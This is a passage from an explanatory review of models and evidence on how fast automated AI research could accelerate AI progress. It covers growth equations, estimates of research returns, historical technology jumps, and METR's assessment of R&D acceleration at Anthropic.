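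Ord also says the model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because A measures how efficiently AI runs, not how intelligent it is. This makes the model conservative in one way, since automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Rounds of improvement

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Hardly anyone expects this to happen literally. The date marks a point before which something outside the model must slow growth down. Ord shows that even the mathematical result depends on the choice of formula. Take this alternative:

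dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which keeps rising slowly as A rises. Starting from 10, A passes 500 after one unit of time and 24 million after two, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. Research might follow this formula if each automated researcher's contribution grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, for example because they learned a little from one another.

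Ord considers this case narrow, since a slight change to the formula restores the singularity or removes the acceleration. AI systems improve in rounds, though the equations above treat improvement as continuous. In each round, researchers design a system, train it and put it to work on the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. His more important result is that if the generation time stays constant, the total gain in a year is finite, however large the gain from each round, because only a limited number of rounds fit into a year.

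Reaching infinity by a finite date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for the total to stay finite. Ord illustrates this with a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does the research that doubles computing speeds. The first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with the whole infinite series ending after four years. If the rounds instead took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length would grow without limit and there would be no singularity, however much each round achieved.

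Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. More efficient training can shorten a generation, as Eth and Davidson suggest, but some minimum time probably remains. He describes a plausible path in which growth speeds up while generations get shorter, continues at a high but constant percentage rate once they can get no shorter, and finally levels off.

This rules out infinite growth but still allows a fast takeoff. If rounds never took less than a month and each one doubled A, software would improve about 4,000-fold in a year. With three-month rounds, it would improve 16-fold, still far more than the present threefold. A gradual outcome requires the rounds to stay long and the gain from each to stay small. Ord warns that automation could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve.

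### Linked loops

Automated research could improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in each sector speeds up the others, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops are strong enough together, even if none would be enough alone.

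Improvements in software and hardware together can make growth accelerate even when neither could alone. In a made-up example, a 1 percent improvement in software raises the pace of software progress by 0.8 percent and the pace of hardware progress by 0.4 percent. A 1 percent improvement in hardware raises them by 0.3 and 0.7 percent. Pace here means dA/dt, where A is the level of the technology, so the growth rate increases only if pace rises by more than 1 percent when A rises by 1 percent. Software alone raises its own pace by only 0.8 percent, and hardware alone by only 0.7 percent. But when both improve by 1 percent, the pace of each rises by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates.

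In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

The result follows from two assumptions, that the sectors help each other a good deal and that automation keeps spreading fast enough to outweigh the tasks that are hard to automate. Takeoff can be gradual only if at least one of these is false. Showing that r is below 1 for software is no longer enough to establish a gradual takeoff, because improvements in chips could make up the difference.

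However, the loops most likely to explode are also the slowest. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50 percent from software alone, about 65 percent from chip technology alone and about 80 percent from chip production alone. These figures are judgements rather than outputs of a model. A boom in factory building would also be easy to notice, and six years of growth fed partly by rising output could look like Christiano's slow takeoff for most of that time.

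In a review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion about the wider economy. Automating all production, so that machines can build more machines, would by itself dramatically raise economic growth, while automating research might not. Explosive economic growth is therefore possible without a software-driven explosion, and evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

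### Self-sustaining acceleration

The standard model begins once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that applies earlier, while people still do part of it: if the number of people and chips stopped growing today, would AI progress still speed up? They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the same λ/β as before;
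- how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI;
- how strongly AI capability responds to more efficient software.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. On past evidence, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling each year. The loop then sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

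The actual figure seems to be lower than 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point, whereas 15 percent would have made them more than nine times as productive. Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated, and research also needs computing power, so it does not speed up as much as the engineers do.

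If the return to research were 1.5 instead of 1, the requirement would fall from 15 percent per point to about 10, only slightly above the 9 percent figure. That figure is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest models to add more per point than earlier ones did. Their calculation is evidence that AI progress has not been sustaining its own acceleration so far, but it does not rule out that it will in the near future.

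The same framework shows how an acceleration could end early. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would only double. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve whatever caused the stall.

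AI progress could also accelerate on narrow tasks but not on most others. Computers can easily check improvements to an algorithm and solutions to many problems in mathematics and programming. If the skills that speed up AI research are mostly of this kind, software efficiency could take off while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy grew at an ordinary pace. Takeoff would then be fast in AI research but gradual almost everywhere else, unless the narrow systems discovered ways to make AI learn more broadly.

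Acceleration lasts only if the three numbers stay high as AI improves. A gradual outcome requires at least one of them to remain low or to fall in time. An appendix describes an extreme case of this, in which better algorithms help only in larger training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, capability would then eventually stop rising, however good the algorithms became.

### Limits on working in parallel

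The standard equation allows for duplicated work through λ, but it sets no upper limit on the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, a workforce a million times as large always makes progress a thousand times as fast. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, considers this implausible. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, productivity will not double within ten minutes, because they have to find, make and test each improvement before they can build on it.

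AI research has similar limits. Many steps in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more runs at once but do not shorten each run. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine them. Trammell calls the tools for this, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, "parallelization technology". In this model, effective research effort is the smaller of the available workforce and the largest workforce that current tools can put to use.

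Growth after full automation depends on how fast the tools improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but the explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

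An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a software-driven explosion in this model. If Trammell is right that there have usually been too few researchers to reach the limit on how many can usefully work at once, past growth rates cannot show whether an explosion would happen either. To measure that limit, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same length of time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

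Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Copies of an AI system can share everything they know without years of education, so the ceiling might rise sharply when machines take over from people. Individual systems could also become more intelligent, which doesn't require a larger team. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

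This model produces a gradual takeoff only if the tools improve slowly and the ceiling is already close when automation arrives. If today's tools could make good use of 10 million automated researchers, progress would be very fast until it reached the ceiling.

### The time that physical tests take

Some tests are slow because they happen in the physical world. Hendrik Luuk, a scientist at the drug company Pfizer, argues that this creates a dilemma for people who expect a fast takeoff. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), he simulates agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. He defines an agent's intelligence as how often it picks the best available hypothesis instead of guessing at random, which is 10 percent of the time for an ordinary agent and 90 percent for a superintelligent one.

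When none of the hypotheses was a deliberate dead end, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one, because even random guesses often succeeded. When three quarters were dead ends, it finished 7.5 times as fast, because the ordinary agent wasted far more time. The superintelligent agent itself needed 13 steps instead of 12. According to Luuk, intelligence gives a large advantage only when there are many wrong hypotheses to avoid, and ruling them out in the physical world takes slow experiments. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

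The general point is sound, but the simulation adds little evidence for it. The superintelligent agent chooses well 90 percent of the time and the ordinary one 10 percent, so the first can never be more than nine times as fast. When Luuk compares it with an agent that chooses well only 0.9 percent of the time, the limit rises to 100 times and the measured advantage to 55. The simulation also leaves out discoveries made by reasoning alone, and its agents do not run experiments in parallel.

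Luuk argues against a takeoff within minutes or weeks in which AI gains decisive power through new physical technology, but accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital fields. Most AI research is digital, so the argument supports a gradual takeoff in AI ability itself only if AI has to learn something essential from slow physical experiments that it could not learn on a computer.

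### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has justified the growth assumptions. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that because sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary, the claim's defenders need correspondingly strong evidence.

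Thorstad's main evidence against such growth is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

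In the standard model, these figures show that β is above zero, but a slowdown requires β to be larger than λ. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, so it grew roughly three-million-fold over the period, while the eighteenfold fall in research productivity means that research effort rose only about eighteenfold. Chips improved much faster than research effort grew, so r was well above 1, the opposite of what a slowdown requires. AI software may not behave like chips, but the chip figures show that rapidly falling research productivity is compatible with an explosive loop.

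Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth, and that transistors are approaching physical limits. Those limits matter less for a takeoff that runs on existing chips. Other bottlenecks matter more, but even if they capped progress at ten times today's pace, a decade of progress at today's pace would take only a year.

Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers is harder to answer. Chalmers claims that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is Alan Turing, whose greater intelligence let him design a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained. It cannot show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement.

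Ord's mathematics supports this criticism. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether it will without strong assumptions about the formula. The same problem affects any forecast that takes r from past data and applies it to much better software, including gradual forecasts, because an r below 1 today might not stay below 1. A fast takeoff needs high returns only for long enough to compress several years of progress, which is much less than the unlimited growth that Thorstad argues against.

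Finally, Thorstad argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess programs. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, as Ord points out. When a program's Elo rises steadily, its odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially, so whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it.

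Thorstad can still ask what kind of intelligence is supposed to grow by orders of magnitude, because in the standard model a thousandfold gain in A means a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips, not researchers who are a thousand times as clever. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, such a gain would add about 45 points to the capabilities index, nearly three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

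## What historical data show about research returns, compute and continuity

In the growth models, acceleration depends on r, the ratio of λ to β. Nobody can yet observe r after full automation, so economists estimate it from years when people did the research. The evidence Chan and colleagues cite for diminishing returns across many fields comes from *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020).

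Bloom and colleagues measured research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. A software-driven explosion would multiply only the researchers, so the relevant r is lower than estimates based on spending. Research effort has also never grown as fast as automation could make it grow. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that an automated workforce could grow that much in months or years, even if efficiency improved no faster than it does now.

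### Estimates of r for AI

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who published them in 2025. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of research effort with the improvement of software in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error). They used academic publishing as a stand-in for effort. They had only an average rate of software improvement for each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

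Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90 percent intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The interval for reinforcement learning means that doubling research effort would eventually make software anywhere from about 30 percent better to more than six times as good. An r above 1 is more likely than not in each field, but only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

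Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, roughly their shares of research spending, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts r at 0.96, just below the threshold.

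### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues turn r into a forecast by averaging the central estimates for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of software quality, A, is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. A must double about 8.5 times (log₂(10)/0.39) for progress to become ten times as fast.

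They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, based on the rate at which training has become more efficient according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Nine doublings then take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and adds nothing for the sudden arrival of millions of automated researchers. But it leaves out shortages of computing power or data. The equation reaches infinity after about 19 months, so progress reaches the tenfold pace only if nothing outside the model slows it until shortly before then.

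A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Growth models usually cap λ at 1 to allow for duplicated work, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) does. With λ at 1 and β still at 1.01, r is 0.99 and progress never accelerates.

However, a lower λ calls for a lower β, because when software improves at a steady rate, the data give a much better estimate of their ratio, r = λ/β, than of either number separately. If r stays at 1.39, capping λ at 1 lowers β to 0.72, and the tenfold pace takes 23 months. The table shows how the result changes with this and other assumptions.

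| Version of the calculation | λ | β | r | First doubling | Doublings | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 9 | 17 months |
| Efficiency now triples each year | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 7.6 months | 9 | 29 months |
| λ capped, β unchanged | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 4.5 months | – | Never |
| λ capped, β refitted | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 12 | 23 months |
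| Much duplicated work, β refitted | 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 24 | 44 months |

The number of doublings matters as much as the time they take. Nine doublings make software about 500 times as efficient, while 24 make it 17 million times as efficient. If software reaches its physical limits before completing the doublings needed, progress never becomes ten times as fast, even though r started well above 1.

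### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

The historical estimates come from years when computing power grew very quickly. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger machines, or from ideas that worked only on larger machines. If so, r would be lower than estimated when the stock of chips is fixed.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most cover only pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, and leave out later improvements, such as further training on specific skills and better software for using tools. The estimates may also undervalue gains in capability by counting them only as extra researchers.

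Publication counts could bias the result either way. Some progress in language models came from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses connections between layers that researchers first developed for computer vision. A narrow count misses those researchers, while a broad one includes many whose work had no effect on language models. When a count leaves groups out, the direction of the bias depends on whether they grew faster or slower than the groups included. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research grew more slowly than research at AI companies, in which case figures from OpenAI alone overstate the growth of effort and understate r.

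Another limitation is that the estimates measure training efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. The feedback loop depends on how many automated researchers a company can run, which is determined by how little computing power a trained model needs to run. Nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns for both kinds of efficiency.

### Improvements that need large computers

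In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform equally well. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, but the measured figure was only 7.9.

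Gundlach and colleagues found much larger gains when they varied the scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate a 352-fold gain from the switch to an early transformer. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data brought a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two advances account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers could reconstruct. At a small budget of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain.

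Estimates of r are proportional to the growth rate of software, so they depend on which figure is used. If the 22,000-fold figure gives an r of 1.9, the 3,360-fold figure gives about 1.5 and the 20-fold figure gives about 0.6.

The lowest figure is too pessimistic for a leading company, which already has enough chips to benefit from large-scale ideas. But a company whose stock of chips stopped growing might find fewer such ideas. Gundlach and colleagues point out that algorithms of this kind can look unimpressive in small tests, so developers may need ever larger experiments to recognise them.

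Their extrapolation starts from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It also stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length, and leaves out most improvements in training data. It is therefore better evidence that past estimates of r depend on scale than it is for lowering them by any particular amount.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

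Whitfill and Wu asked how well extra labour makes up for a shortage of computing power, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, more and better thinking can compensate for fewer experiments. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however many researchers there are, and an explosion on fixed chips would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any automation, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

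The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by shifting strongly towards computing power, it is a good substitute for labour. In the simplest version of the model, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 2.58. This implies that a shortage of chips would not prevent an explosion.

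Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even as computing power became cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on experiments, so they probably could not do without them. The estimated σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

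Whitfill and Wu therefore get opposite answers from the same companies and prices, depending on whether they assume that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. They do not know whether this assumption is true. Accounting for the size of training runs changed the estimate, which counts against the simple version because the estimate should not have changed if that version were correct.

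The second version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, so the estimate of σ depends almost entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

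Even a middle case, with σ equal to 1, is difficult for the fast scenario. Extra labour then helps only in proportion to its share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about a third. If the stock of chips is fixed, their estimates of r also fall to a third, so even 1.9 becomes roughly 0.6. To overcome this, better software would have to get more research out of the same chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could reduce the compute each experiment needs, or that AI could learn to predict large-scale results from small tests. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, more efficient computation alone does not help, because experiments must grow along with frontier models, but better prediction would.

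### Jumps in past technologies

Christiano's argument for gradual takeoff depends on slightly weaker AI being nearly as useful as the AI that follows it. Historical data can also test this assumption, which would be unlikely to hold if technologies often jumped ahead of their trends.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, searched for such leaps in 38 trends. It measured each leap in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a technology had been gaining two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Twelve of the trends contained at least one clear jump of a century or more, and ten events caused all of these jumps. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons.

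The rate of 12 in 38 is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they suspected contained jumps. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and estimates that only about four would meet the stricter standard. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts the average at one large, clear jump per thousand years of each trend. At that rate, a given technology has about a 1 percent chance of such a jump in any decade, although most known jumps happened after 1800.

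Jumps were also much more common in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to cause an explosion. This supports Christiano's argument, which is about economic value. An AI system could improve suddenly on one test while its overall usefulness rose smoothly.

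Transatlantic flight fits Yudkowsky's argument better. Aeroplanes improved steadily for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Gradual gains in range had produced a sudden change in what planes could do. Grace notes that people can sometimes foresee such jumps. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted that the first intercontinental missile would be far faster than aircraft.

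How far a technology is ahead of its time depends on the trend used for comparison. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been following a steeper curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The steeper curve fitted well until shortly before that date. On many measures, no larger ship appeared for about 40 years after the *Great Eastern*. A growth model of AI could fit past data equally well and fail in the same way.

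AI itself has little history of large jumps. Chess programs' ratings never jumped ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't jump that far in 2012 either, when the neural network AlexNet made a famous advance, though only two years of earlier competition results exist for comparison.

These cases support continuous progress better than they support a gradual takeoff. Compressing five years of AI progress into six months would be a fast takeoff, but AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate jump, which requires at least ten years of progress at once. Progress can also speed up without a jump, but 14 of the 15 trends with sharp changes in growth rate had at least one that coincided with a jump. After one new superconductor in 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. A jump in AI ability would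 therefore be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### Breaks in AI capability trends

Something like this happened on a smaller scale in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of ability: its own capabilities index, an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete half the time. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted later results, to avoid choosing a curve merely because it fit the past.

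Progress accelerated on three of the four measures, but not on the machine-learning problems. The acceleration was best described as a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

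On the capabilities index, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. This steeper trend matters more for takeoff than the initial jump, which was small by historical standards. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, 6.6 points above the record that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set 12 weeks earlier. That put it about ten months ahead of the older trend of 6 points a year.

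Since then, the index has risen in a straight line. A feedback loop that was already strong enough to accelerate progress should have bent the line upwards, especially as companies kept adding chips and staff. However, the shape depends on the index. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates placed Anthropic's Claude Mythos on Epoch AI's existing trend. Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably contains more programming and agent tasks, showed about six months of progress in two months.

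*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats the acceleration as temporary. It fits two S-shaped curves, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning, and predicts a plateau soon unless there is another breakthrough of similar size. The paper judges its curves by how well they match the data used to fit them. This is a weak test because an S-curve and an exponential look much alike until the S-curve begins to flatten. Epoch AI's index showed no flattening in the months after the paper appeared in February 2026. The highest score rose from 156.2 that month to 162.5 in June, slightly faster than the trend.

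A later break appears in research taste, meaning judgement about experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill and expresses the result as a multiplier on computing power. A single exponential trend fits the scores from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5 poorly. The multiplier grew slowly at first and then faster, with the clearest break at GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. *TasteVal* located the break by trying many dates and keeping the one that fit best, so the date is less certain than the change in pace.

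Plotting research taste against Epoch AI's index of general ability, instead of time, shows the same break. Since GPT-5.2, each additional point on the index has therefore brought a larger gain in research taste than before. If that continues, automated researchers could get more out of each experiment, and a steady rise in the index would understate how fast the feedback loop was strengthening.

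## What measurements of AI-assisted research show

The historical data come from years when people did almost all AI research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, so researchers can begin to measure the feedback loop directly. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. It is easy to confuse with acceleration of progress, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they used to. Acceleration is usually much smaller than uplift, because researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments and training runs.

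### Controlled trials

In the best-designed test of labour uplift, AI slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

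The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, because AI tools have improved so much since it was measured. The gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they actually worked still matters, because much of the later evidence on labour uplift consists of people's own estimates.

METR then ran a second trial, and its raw results gave some evidence of a speedup. But by then, many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. In February 2026, METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but it had only very weak evidence of how much faster. Trials like this get harder to run as AI gets more useful, because the people who gain most from AI have the strongest reason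 to avoid working without it.

A speedup can also be larger than the gain in value. Someone who finishes ten tasks in a day instead of one hasn't produced ten times as much value if nine of them were easy for AI and weren't worth doing before.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic's figures show automation spreading quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

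Even if AI did 26 percent of the research work instantly, the company would finish the same work only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74) if people did the other 74 percent at their old pace. A larger speedup has to come from AI helping people with the rest.

According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI uses AI assistance in nearly every part of the company, and its agents help train, evaluate and secure future models. But its GPT-6 model still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

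The amount of code is a poorer measure than the share of work that AI completes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times its earlier level, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More code also means more checking, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests.

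Even so, Thomas Kwa argues in the same *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. In a simple formula, for example, if coding makes up a third of a researcher's work and the rest goes no faster, output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2).

Anthropic's staff have given much higher estimates. In April 2026, the company reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that for this to be true, AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood judged this very unlikely. METR (2026) also found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people struggle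 to answer such questions accurately.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent eleven weeks (12 August to 29 October) studying the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

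Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, which affects how large a recent gain looks. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fit the data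 about equally well.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent gains look too large. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, so that a normal pace afterwards looked like an acceleration.

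Unreleased models help distinguish a lasting change in pace from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit one jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace. Including the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Benchmarks are less informative when models already solve most of the tasks, and METR warns that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks. An alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI published its trend in pretraining loss in November, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which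 models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it would miss an acceleration in that stage.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It calls this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic staff disagreed on the figure.

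If progress is 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the speedup, AI adds about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, progress would be about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.6 (1.9/1.2), not by 1.9.

So far, AI has mostly helped people do research rather than replacing them. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that they now run far more. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

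### What outsiders cannot check

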